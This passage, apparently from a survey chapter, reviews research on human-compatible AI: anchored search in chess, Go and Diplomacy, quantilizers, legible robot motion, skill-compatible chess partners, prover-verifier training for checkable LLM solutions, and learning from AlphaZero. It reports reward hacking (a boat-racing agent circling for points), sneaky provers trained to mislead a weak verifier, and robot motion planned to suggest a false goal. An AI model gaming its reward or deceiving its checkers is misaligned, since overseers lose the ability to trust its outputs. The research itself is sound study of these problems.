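Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a setting. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network considers likely, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move. Jacob and colleagues used Maia both for the probabilities and for the estimates of who is winning, so their search drew only on what networks had learned from human games. A large c keeps the search close to human habits, and a small c lets it follow the values.

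Each move used 50 simulations. The table shows move-matching accuracy in per cent. Each chess row uses the Maia model for the rating in that row, and the Go row uses a network that imitates professionals.

| Human players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
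| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With a suitable c, search improved the predictions in every row. The gains are small, but the margin of error is only about 0.1 points. The improvement is barely visible for players rated 1100 but reaches a full point for those rated 1900, whose best setting also gives the values more weight. This is consistent with stronger players looking further ahead and noticing smaller differences. Search helped even more when a Maia model had to predict players rated above the band it had trained on.

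These results seem to contradict McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who found that search made Maia's predictions worse. The right-hand column resolves most of the conflict, because at c = 0.5 accuracy falls below the no-search figure in every row, by almost four points for the weakest players. Jacob and colleagues explain that the Maia team had used a standard engine's settings, which were chosen for playing strength. Search can improve prediction if the anchor is strong, but makes it worse when the anchor is too weak.

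The searching program also won more games. In matches of 1,000 games against the same network without search, most of the settings tested improved both prediction accuracy and results. Some won over 90 per cent of their games while still predicting people's moves better. A 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. But the opponent was easy to beat, because both programs drew their moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. The network without search therefore sometimes played blunders to which it had given a low probability, and even a short search would catch many of these. Nobody tested the combination against people, so it is unknown whether it plays like someone rated 1900.

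### A penalty in the other direction

The formula for π\* does not describe what tree search does, because the search penalises the divergence with the two policies the other way round. As the simulations accumulate, the program spreads its visits until the total of value and bonus is about the same for every move it keeps trying. If π(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, this means that

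Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a) = α, with λ = c/√N,

for some constant α. That is the condition for maximising expected value minus λ · KL(τ ‖ π), and its solution is π(a) = λ · τ(a)/(α − Q(a)). (The paper prints λ as c multiplied by √N, but the selection rule implies division, so a longer search with the same c has a weaker anchor.)

For the three moves in the earlier example, λ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.26 and 0.14, and λ = 0.1 gives 0.17, 0.08 and 0.75. These are similar to the earlier ones, with somewhat more weight on the best move.

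For very rare moves, the two penalties differ much more. Suppose there are only two moves, and people play one of them 9,999 times in 10,000. Under the first penalty, the rare move must be better by 9.2λ to become the more likely choice. Under the tree-search penalty, an advantage of 2λ is enough, however rare the move. In theory, tree search therefore allows rare moves much more readily. In practice, a search of 50 simulations will hardly ever try a move to which the human network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it can't learn the value of a move it never tries. Jacob and colleagues did not find the direction of the penalty critical in their experiments.

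### Learning when to trust the search

A single c or λ sets the same trade-off between habit and value in every position, but people play some positions on instinct and calculate hard in others.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) replaces the fixed exchange rate with a learned one. An unchanged Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, and Stockfish evaluates each of them. A small network with 1.7 million parameters takes Maia-3's probabilities and Stockfish's evaluations as input and adjusts the probabilities. It learns from human games how far players at a given level follow the results of calculation. The adjustments start at zero, so before training Matilda is identical to Maia-3. Limiting the choice to 16 moves rarely excludes the move a player actually made. Even above a rating of 3000, that move is among them 99.7 per cent of the time.

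In fast games between players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. To find out how much of the gain came from search, Carlson trained smaller versions on the same data with and without Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations reduced the average prediction penalty by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. Without them, the extra training on strong players produced a gain of only about half a per cent. Using Leela's evaluations instead gave about the same results for players rated up to 3000. The benefit was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

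Elite online games are unreliable evidence of how humans calculate. Carlson found that bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up 76 to 98 per cent of the raw data rated above 3000. Removing them left 105 human players in that band of the test. Anyone who consulted an engine without getting caught would still be in the data and would make Stockfish's evaluations look like good predictors of human thought. The best answer to this worry comes from Go, where search improved the prediction of professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go engines existed, about as much as it did for games from 2025. Search made no real difference for amateurs.

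Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1 per cent for players rated 2500 to 2800. We can infer little from this about whether those players calculate, or whether there is a sharp boundary at 2800, because Carlson ran Stockfish on all positions above that rating but only on the slower games below it, about 6 per cent of the total. The chess results of Jacob and colleagues, which show a benefit growing gradually from ratings of 1100 to 1900, are better evidence for players below the elite.

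By contrast, search made the champion models of Sogliuzzo and colleagues much less accurate. Adapting Maia-2 to each champion raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent, but adding a search of 100 simulations cut it to 26.3 per cent. A weak anchor doesn't seem to explain the drop. Dividing their c of 1.5 by the square root of 100 gives a λ of 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.14 for the c = 1 column in the table above, where accuracy hardly fell. Unless the two programs scored positions on very different scales, something else went wrong, perhaps in the value estimates.

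To measure style, the researchers plotted each move as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar changes to the board close together, and divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid. They then compared the share of moves in each square for the model and the real player, using a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Adding search reduced the average difference from 0.141 to 0.101, which was also the difference between the two most similar champions. When the researchers split a champion's own games into two sets, the sets differed by 0.046 on average.

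A program can score well on this test if its overall mix of moves is right, even if it doesn't choose the right move in any particular position. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may only have spread the moves more evenly over the map, which would bring the figures closer together without making the style more faithful. Accuracy fell by 19 points, so that explanation deserves at least as much weight as the one they favour.

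### Games with simultaneous moves

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and 18 are enough to win. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An order can support another player's unit, and players need such support to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

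The value of an order depends on what six other players order at the same moment, so tree search doesn't work here, and programs use an algorithm called hedge instead. Before each turn, the program simulates many rounds of that turn and keeps a running average, Q(a), of what each action would have earned against the actions the others chose. In the next round, each player picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/κ), where κ (kappa) shrinks as the rounds go on, so players increasingly favour the actions with the highest averages. The players keep adjusting until, on average over the rounds, none of them would have gained much by always playing some other action.

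The version by Jacob and colleagues, piKL-hedge, adds the human anchor:

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ).

When κ has shrunk to zero, this is τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as before, except that the values now change because each player's values depend on the others' policies. The researchers proved that, in the long run, the resulting policy's divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the anchor gives all actions equal probability, the method reduces to a standard economic model of fallible players, in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses.

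An imitation network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a second network, also trained on human games, estimates each player's position after the turn. The researchers tested how well the program predicted people's orders in 226 games, and how it scored over 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. At λ = 0.1 it predicted people as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001 it beat search without an anchor by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy.

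In the last result, staying closer to human play made the program stronger instead of weakening it. In chess, a move that departs from human habits can still help if it is good, but a Diplomacy player depends on others, and a program that expects unrealistic orders from them will plan badly. However, piKL-hedge had only a slim lead in a mixed pool of eight programs. It averaged 32.9 per cent of the points, against 31.3 per cent for a similar program without an anchor, with a margin of error of 0.7 on each.

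### Expecting others to be more human than oneself

piKL-hedge uses the same λ for every player, including itself, as if all were equally attached to human habits. Real players vary, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a range. In their algorithm, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), each simulated player draws a new λ in every round, usually 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability. A player sticks fairly closely to human habits when λ is 0.1 and almost ignores them when it is 0.0001.

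After the imaginary rounds, the program chooses its real orders with λ = 0.0001, so it treats the other players as more human-anchored than itself. It does this because the anchor is used both to model other people and to restrain the program's own orders. The model should be as realistic as possible, but the restraint lowers the program's score, because the best reply to human-like play need not be human-like. The other players don't know that one of them is unusual and will act as if the program were like them, so it must work out their orders on that assumption before looking for its own best reply.

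An agent could go further and assume that the other players behave exactly like the imitation network. BRBot, a program trained on that assumption, averaged 18 per cent of the points in a mixed population of programs, against 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus, the agent that used DiL-piKL. The imitation network blunders more than people do, and BRBot learned to rely on those blunders. With DiL-piKL's range of λ values, the simulated opponents avoid the worst of them.

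The limit on novelty barely restricts Diplodocus. At λ = 0.0001, even an order 5,000 times rarer than the favourite needs an advantage of less than 0.001 to overtake it. The researchers raise λ to 0.01 on the first turn so that the program's openings vary and look more like people's. For the rest of the game, it fits in with people mainly because it predicts their play accurately and chooses from a short list of plausible orders. These were enough for its two versions to place first and third by Elo rating in a tournament with people.

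The anchor also mattered during training, because starting from human data isn't enough to keep a system human-like. DNVI, a self-play program that started from a network imitating people, drifted away from human play as it trained, just as DORA did from a random start. Diplodocus-High, which trained with a fixed anchor throughout, improved its score while its network still predicted human orders well.

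### Quantilizers

A KL penalty discourages departures from human behaviour but doesn't limit them, so a high enough estimated value can outweigh the penalty for almost any departure. That is tolerable when the value estimates are right, but outside games they may be badly wrong because the people who wrote the reward function forgot something. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It maximised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

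Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter rule called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected value, keeps only the top fraction q, and picks at random from what is left. Here q is a share of the probability in a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. If q = 0.1 and the base is the human policy in the three-move example, the top tenth is all of C's 0.05 and 0.05 of B's 0.25, so the quantilizer plays B and C half the time each and never plays A. With q = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10.

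Throwing away everything but a fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. So π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q for every action, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of the human base, and this holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected value, because a policy that gives some action a probability above τ(a)/q breaks the guarantee if that action happens to be the only costly one. Within this cap, a system does best by giving the best actions as much probability as they are allowed before moving on to the next best.

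The quantilizer's limit applies to anything that people rarely cause, including confusion. If 2 per cent of human moves baffle an observer, at most 20 per cent of this quantilizer's moves will. The KL-anchored policy gives a much weaker guarantee. With values between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it can multiply an action's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An action that people take once in 10,000 times could reach a probability of 69 per cent, whereas the quantilizer would keep it to at most one in 1,000. Systems that pick a single action by adding a score for value to a score for likeness to human behaviour can be worse still. Carey points out that when the possible actions form a continuum, the loss from such a choice can be unlimited.

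The quantilizer's guarantee limits harm only relative to the base, so if people occasionally cause disasters, the quantilizer may cause them ten times as often. A program would also have to learn the base from data, and if it overestimates the probability of a terrible action, the bound on that action will be too loose.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If harm adds up from one decision to the next, the factor stays at 1/q, but some harm comes only from combinations. Suppose a partner can cope with one baffling move but not with three in a row. If people make such a move one time in 50, independently each time, they make three in a row once in 125,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may make such a move one time in five, and three in a row once in 125 attempts, which is 1,000 times the human rate. Applying the rule once to a whole plan avoids this, but requires a distribution over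 entire human plans.

Unforeseen benefits cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of human actions do 100 units of unmeasured harm and another 1 per cent do 100 units of unmeasured good, so that people break even on average. If the top tenth of actions happens to contain all the harmful ones and none of the beneficial ones, a quantilizer that picks from it will lose 10 units on average. Carey worked out which policy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. The quantilizer has the best guarantee if the unmeasured part of the goal can add only a limited amount of good. If only the harm is limited, either pure imitation or pure optimisation does better. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

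Carey also tried the method on three simple simulations with deliberately faulty goals. In one, a pinball game, players could run up a huge score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalised. Quantilizers beat pure optimisers in all three simulations, but they substantially beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one case in which the guarantee applied in theory. Part of the reason may be that each quantilizer learned by imitating only the best-scoring recordings, and the top eighth of the 380 pinball games is fewer than 50.

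## Choose actions a weaker partner can follow

The methods so far judge an action by how likely a person would be to take it. But someone who works with the system needs to be able to tell what it is doing and carry on from where it stops. Resemblance to people doesn't guarantee this, as the heavy defeat of the chess team led by a Maia model showed, and it isn't necessary either. For example, a chess program that is two pawns ahead might trade off most of the pieces to reach an ending that a novice can win, even if few club players would have thought of doing so. The methods in this section therefore build an observer or a partner into the objective, and reward the system for what the observer or partner can infer, continue or check.

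### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, where an observer who knows the robot's goal can infer its path, from legible motion, where an observer who sees the path can infer the goal.

Both inferences rest on an idea from psychology, that people expect others to act efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. An observer who knows the goal then finds a path less likely the more it costs:

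P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path)/s),

where s sets how much waste the observer tolerates. Bayes' rule turns this round. If all goals are equally likely at the start, then

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour/s),

where the detour is the extra cost of the whole journey if that is the goal. It equals the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest route from the starting point.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot hand starts 60 cm short of the two objects. The green one, its target, is 10 cm to the left, and the red one is 10 cm to the right. Let a path's cost be its length, and let s be 5 cm. The table compares three paths by the hand's position when it has covered half the forward distance.

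| Position halfway | Detour if the goal is green | Detour if the goal is red | Probability of green | Likelihood of the path, compared with the straight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm left (straight path) | 0 cm | 3.1 cm | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 cm left | 6.9 cm | 17.7 cm | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 40 cm left | 31.6 cm | 47.5 cm | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Halfway along the straight path, the observer is still fairly unsure of the goal. If the hand exaggerates its movement to the left, the goal becomes much clearer, because that would be a very wasteful way to reach the red object. But it is also a somewhat wasteful way to reach the green one, so an observer who knows the goal finds the exaggerated path only a quarter as likely as the straight one. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict in this way. They score a whole motion for legibility by averaging the probability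 of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part because a partner gains most from knowing the goal early.

A person who sees the hand 40 cm off course may decide that it is heading for neither object. The formula doesn't allow for this. It assumes the hand is heading for one of the two, so a wider swing always makes the goal a little clearer. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far a path could stray from the expected one. In its studies with novice users, exaggeration made the motion more legible up to that limit. Beyond it, the motion became confusing and users grew less confident that they knew the robot's intent, so legible motion must stay fairly predictable.

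*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the same mathematics to deception. A robot that can calculate which path reveals its goal can also calculate which path suggests a false goal. Any method that models a weaker mind to help it can also be used to mislead it, as the chess experiments also show.

### Two team games

Players already know the goal in chess, so Hamade and colleagues instead measured whether a weaker partner could continue the game successfully. They used two forms of team chess in which a strong program and a weak one play the same colour against another such pair.

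In the first, the coin game, a coin toss decides which partner plays each move, and the partners can't consult. In the second, hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which piece of that type to move and where. People also play this version. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when a weaker player is his hand, he often picks moves that suit his partner even though they aren't the best.

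The weak partner on each side was Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The strong partner on the opposing team was a version of Leela with a rating of about 3050. An ordinary engine like Leela chooses each move as if it will also play all the later ones. Hamade and colleagues built three agents that account for the weak partner in different ways.

The *tree* agent combines Maia 1100 with Monte Carlo tree search, much like the anchored search of Jacob and colleagues, and uses nothing from Leela. It therefore searches continuations that a weak player might choose.

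The *expector* calculates the effect of the coin directly. Suppose move A gives its team an 80 per cent chance of winning if the strong partner plays the team's next move but 40 per cent if the weak partner does, while move B gives 70 and 64 per cent. Leela would play A. With a fair coin, A averages 60 per cent and B averages 67, so the expector plays B. The real program looks two half-moves ahead, to the opposing team's reply and its own team's next move. Either member of each team may play, so there are four equally likely cases. The expector simulates each case with models of the other three players and uses Leela to judge the resulting positions. In hand and brain, it names the piece type with the best average result over the moves its partner is likely to choose.

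The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, so that it learns how much a position is worth when a weak player makes half the moves. Hamade and colleagues expected that learning Maia's moves as well as Leela's would weaken the agent, so they trained another version on Leela's moves alone. That version was much stronger at ordinary chess but scored 52 per cent in the coin game, compared with 55 per cent for the original.

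The table shows each agent's score against Leela's team, followed by its score against Leela in ordinary chess. An even match would give 50 per cent. Where an agent has a separate version for each team game, the last column shows the coin version's score.

| Strong partner | Coin game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
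| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the expector's and the attuned agent's hand-and-brain scores differ from these by a point or so.)

All three new agents lost heavily to Leela on their own, so they did not win by being better at chess. The tree agent scored 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to a rating roughly 900 points below Leela's, yet it was the better partner in both games. Being weaker than Leela and more like their partner doesn't explain the agents' wins either, because Maia (bottom row) fits that description best and did worst. Hamade and colleagues also let Maia play without a brain against Leela's hand-and-brain team. It scored 40 per cent, so a brain that only ever names the piece its partner already wanted to move would lose to that team.

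### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

The researchers measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning. In the expector's games, its own moves lowered that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Their partners were identical Maias, but the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move while Leela's partner lost 4.21. The expector's moves were therefore about 0.2 points worse than Leela's, while its partner's moves were about 0.8 points better than those of Leela's partner.

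That gap could arise because a strong player makes the game easier for its own partner or harder for the opposing partner. To measure the second effect, called *tricking*, the researchers compared a Maia's replies to the strong opponent with its replies to the weak one. The Maia lost 1.38 points more when replying to the expector than when replying to the expector's partner. The difference was 0.54 points for the tree agent and 0.25 for the attuned agent. Leela is by far the strongest of the four players, but its moves had no such effect, presumably because it sets traps that would catch another engine.

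A strong player *helps* its partner Maia if that Maia plays better when the strong player made the team's previous move. The expector clearly helped, and the effect was largest when Leela had moved in between. The expector seems to have preferred setting a trap when a weak opponent was about to move. The attuned agent gave its partner no more immediate help than Leela did. But the attuned and tree agents both had a slower effect, steering the game towards positions where their own Maia played better than the opposing Maia, even when neither strong player had just moved.

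To separate the two strategies, Hamade and colleagues built one expector that could only trick and another that could only help. In the coin game, the tricking version scored 62.5 per cent and the helping version 57.0, compared with 66.5 for the full version. Helping alone was therefore enough to beat Leela's team, but tricking alone did better. The researchers suggest that tricking is also easier, because a trap only has to work on the very next move, while help must still be useful after the opponent replies.

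In hand and brain, the expector was the only agent whose choices led its partner to make better moves than the partner would have made alone. The tree agent's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse. It seems to have won by making the other team play worse. After the tree agent corrected its partner's choice, the other team lost 4.8 points on the next move, compared with 3.8 after a correction by Leela.

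Hamade and colleagues conclude that all three agents play "more intelligibly to weaker partners" than Leela does. The scores support only the narrower claim that the agents are better at winning games with weak players on both sides. The 57 per cent figure is the better guide for someone who shares a task with a machine, because there is usually no weak opponent to trick. It equals a lead of about 50 Elo points, which is useful but modest.

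### What a test with people would need

Hamade and colleagues leave trials with human partners to future work. In their experiments, the expector could consult the same Maia model that was playing beside it, an advantage no system has with a human partner.

To test how much this advantage matters, the researchers replaced the weak partner with models of 23 individual Lichess players, while the expector kept using the standard Maia model closest in rating. The expector's median score was 53.3 per cent, and it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 players. For two other players, the researchers also built expectors that used the player's own model. These scored 68 and 66.5 per cent, compared with 57 and 53 per cent for expectors that used Maia 1900, so most of the benefit depends on knowing the particular partner.

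The method failed when the partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100. An expector that modelled its partner as Maia scored 44 per cent with it, while one that modelled its partner as Stockfish scored 55 per cent. So a partner's style matters as well as its skill. People surely play more like Maia than like Stockfish, but Maia predicts only about half of their moves, so they may benefit less than the simulated partners did.

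Misjudging the partner's level can also do harm. The tree agent built for Maia 1100 scored 41.5 per cent when both weak players were Maia 1900, while the one built for Maia 1900 scored 51 per cent with Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues think this is probably because agents built for weak players take more risks to set traps, which better players don't fall for. If so, a system that is unsure of a person's ability should lean towards overestimating it.

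A trial with people would have to assign players of known rating at random to Leela, a skill-compatible agent or a human-like one, without telling them which. It should include opposing teams with no weak member, since any gain against those teams must come from the agent helping its partner. It should record the final score, how well people play right after their partner's moves, and whether they improve as they get used to the partner. The number of games needed is manageable. The standard error of a score over n independent games is at most 0.5/√n, so a score of 57 per cent would be two standard errors above an even result after about 200 games, and a score of 53.3 per cent after about 900. Games by the same person are not independent, so a real trial would need more.

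### Prover-verifier training

Written reasoning is easier to test on people, because a reader can judge a short solution in under a minute. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran such a test with language models that solve school mathematics problems. By "legibility" they mean that a reader can check whether a solution is correct. "Checkable" is a clearer word here, because checking a solution is different from inferring a robot's goal.

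OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as they did with less optimised ones.

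The remedy uses a strong model, the *prover*, to write solutions and a weak model, the *verifier*, to score how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Ideally, the prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (*soundness*).

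Training goes in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on problems with known answers. The prover then trains against the verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns to reject them and the sneaky prover has to find new ways to mislead it. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier still accepts after this training.

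The exact reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores no better than average gets −1. One that scores above average gets a reward equal to the margin, which is positive if the solution suits the role and negative if it doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution 0.8 above average gets 0.8, and an equally convincing wrong one gets −0.8. A version that put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different writing styles, so the verifier could judge solutions by their style instead of checking the mathematics.

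This training improves accuracy less than training for correctness alone, a shortfall known as the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports half the gain. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60 per cent with this training and 80 per cent with training for correctness alone.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions but solved fewer problems. Training only for correct answers makes solutions harder to check, and this method avoided that, but it didn't make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

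Kirchner and colleagues also report that people, like the small verifier, found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and the researchers call the study potentially flawed.

The method also needs a verifier of the right size. It worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If the effect is real, a verifier that suits one prover may be too weak for the next generation, and nobody can choose how capable the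 human reader is. The experiment also used problems that most adults could solve with more time, so it did not test whether people could check solutions to problems beyond their ability.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may arise because the same text has to both find the answer and convince a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving these jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained a *solver* only to be correct. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier and must keep the same final answer. As before, a sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers.

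On school mathematics, translation barely reduced accuracy, from 57.0 per cent for the solver to 56.9 per cent for the translated solutions. A single prover trained in the original way reached only 22.3 per cent. That comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have lowered its accuracy. They did not test the translations on people either, though they found that the text became shorter and better structured.

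The translator's argument only has to agree with the solver's answer, so it may differ from the reasoning the solver used. This is good enough for a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right, but less useful to a partner who has to take over halfway, before there is an answer to translate.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested that situation directly. The researchers cut off the written reasoning of 12 language models at different points and had much smaller models finish the problems. The more accurate models tended to leave reasoning that was harder to continue, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and ease of continuation. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked second to last for how easily the smaller models could continue its reasoning. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first,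 so a capable model need not be hard to follow. The weaker partners were programs, as in the chess experiments.

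## Let the system surpass people, then learn from it

Each approach so far restricts the system for the sake of the people around it, and each restriction weakens its performance. An anchored program passes over good moves that people rarely play, the chess agents that made good partners lost heavily to Leela on their own, and training for checkable solutions made a language model less accurate. The opposite approach is to leave the system unrestricted, study what it finds, and bring people up to its level. Its supporters want to remove the limit they think human data places on discovery, since a program trained to reproduce human decisions is not rewarded for finding what people have missed.

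### Move 37 and training without human games

The standard example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. A program that only predicts human moves would therefore almost never play it.

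Move 37 is weaker evidence against training on human data than it looks. *AlphaDDA*, a paper on matching AlphaZero's strength to human training partners, notes that AlphaGo had learned from a large database of expert moves as well as from self-play. Learning from human games didn't stop AlphaGo from finding the move, because it also used self-play and search.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play, without human games. In 2017 DeepMind found that this network played better than one trained on human games, though it was worse at predicting people's moves. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. After his defeat, Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

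David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), extend the argument beyond games in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to VentureBeat, which calls the essay conceptual and forward-looking, they expect AI systems to rely less and less on data from people and to improve by gathering their own through interaction with the world. The evidence still comes mostly from tasks like Go, where the result of the game shows how well the program did. In other tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as success and may choose badly, as happened with the boat-racing program.

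### Human concepts in a self-taught network

People can learn more easily from a system whose knowledge overlaps with theirs. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players already have. For each idea, such as whether a player still has both bishops, they wrote a function that gives the right answer for any position. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts that answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others. If a probe works much better on the trained network than on an untrained one or on the board position alone, training has made that knowledge easier to read from the network.

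Probes could at least partly recover many human concepts. For many, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. The researchers also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, and the values settled close to those players commonly use. Piece values came first, while king safety and mobility gained weight later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, described a similar order based on games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results.

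A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose moves. The match with human concepts is also weaker in places. AlphaZero's representation of threats first came to resemble Stockfish's, then diverged from it as AlphaZero grew stronger. Most of the patterns the researchers found in the later layers, where one would look for anything new, remain unexplained.

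*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found a further weakness in a different chess network. Probes fitted to ordinary positions detected some human concepts well, with nearly 86 per cent accuracy for pawn play in the centre. They were less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. Fitting new probes to Chess960 positions didn't solve the problem, and for several concepts the new probes were even less accurate. Part of what the probes detect may therefore be memorised arrangements of pieces rather than concepts.

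Another difficulty in learning from AlphaZero is that its choice of openings developed in the opposite direction from people's. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they broadened their choice over the centuries. At the start of training, AlphaZero was about equally likely to play any of the 20 legal first moves, and it then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy. If their figures are converted into numbers of equally likely moves, human variety grew from about 1.3 moves to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 20 to 7.3.

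Separate training runs also ended with opposite preferences. In one important position of the Ruy Lopez opening, one run gave a knight move 93 per cent probability, while another gave it 5.5 per cent and favoured a pawn move. Grandmasters consider the two moves about equally good, so a player who copied either version would pick up a strong preference that came from chance in its training. Anyone learning from a superhuman program therefore has to separate its discoveries from these accidental preferences.

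### Teaching chess grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for knowledge that people lack. They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, since whatever separates those versions is probably advanced. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights v, nearly all of them zero, chosen so that

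v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

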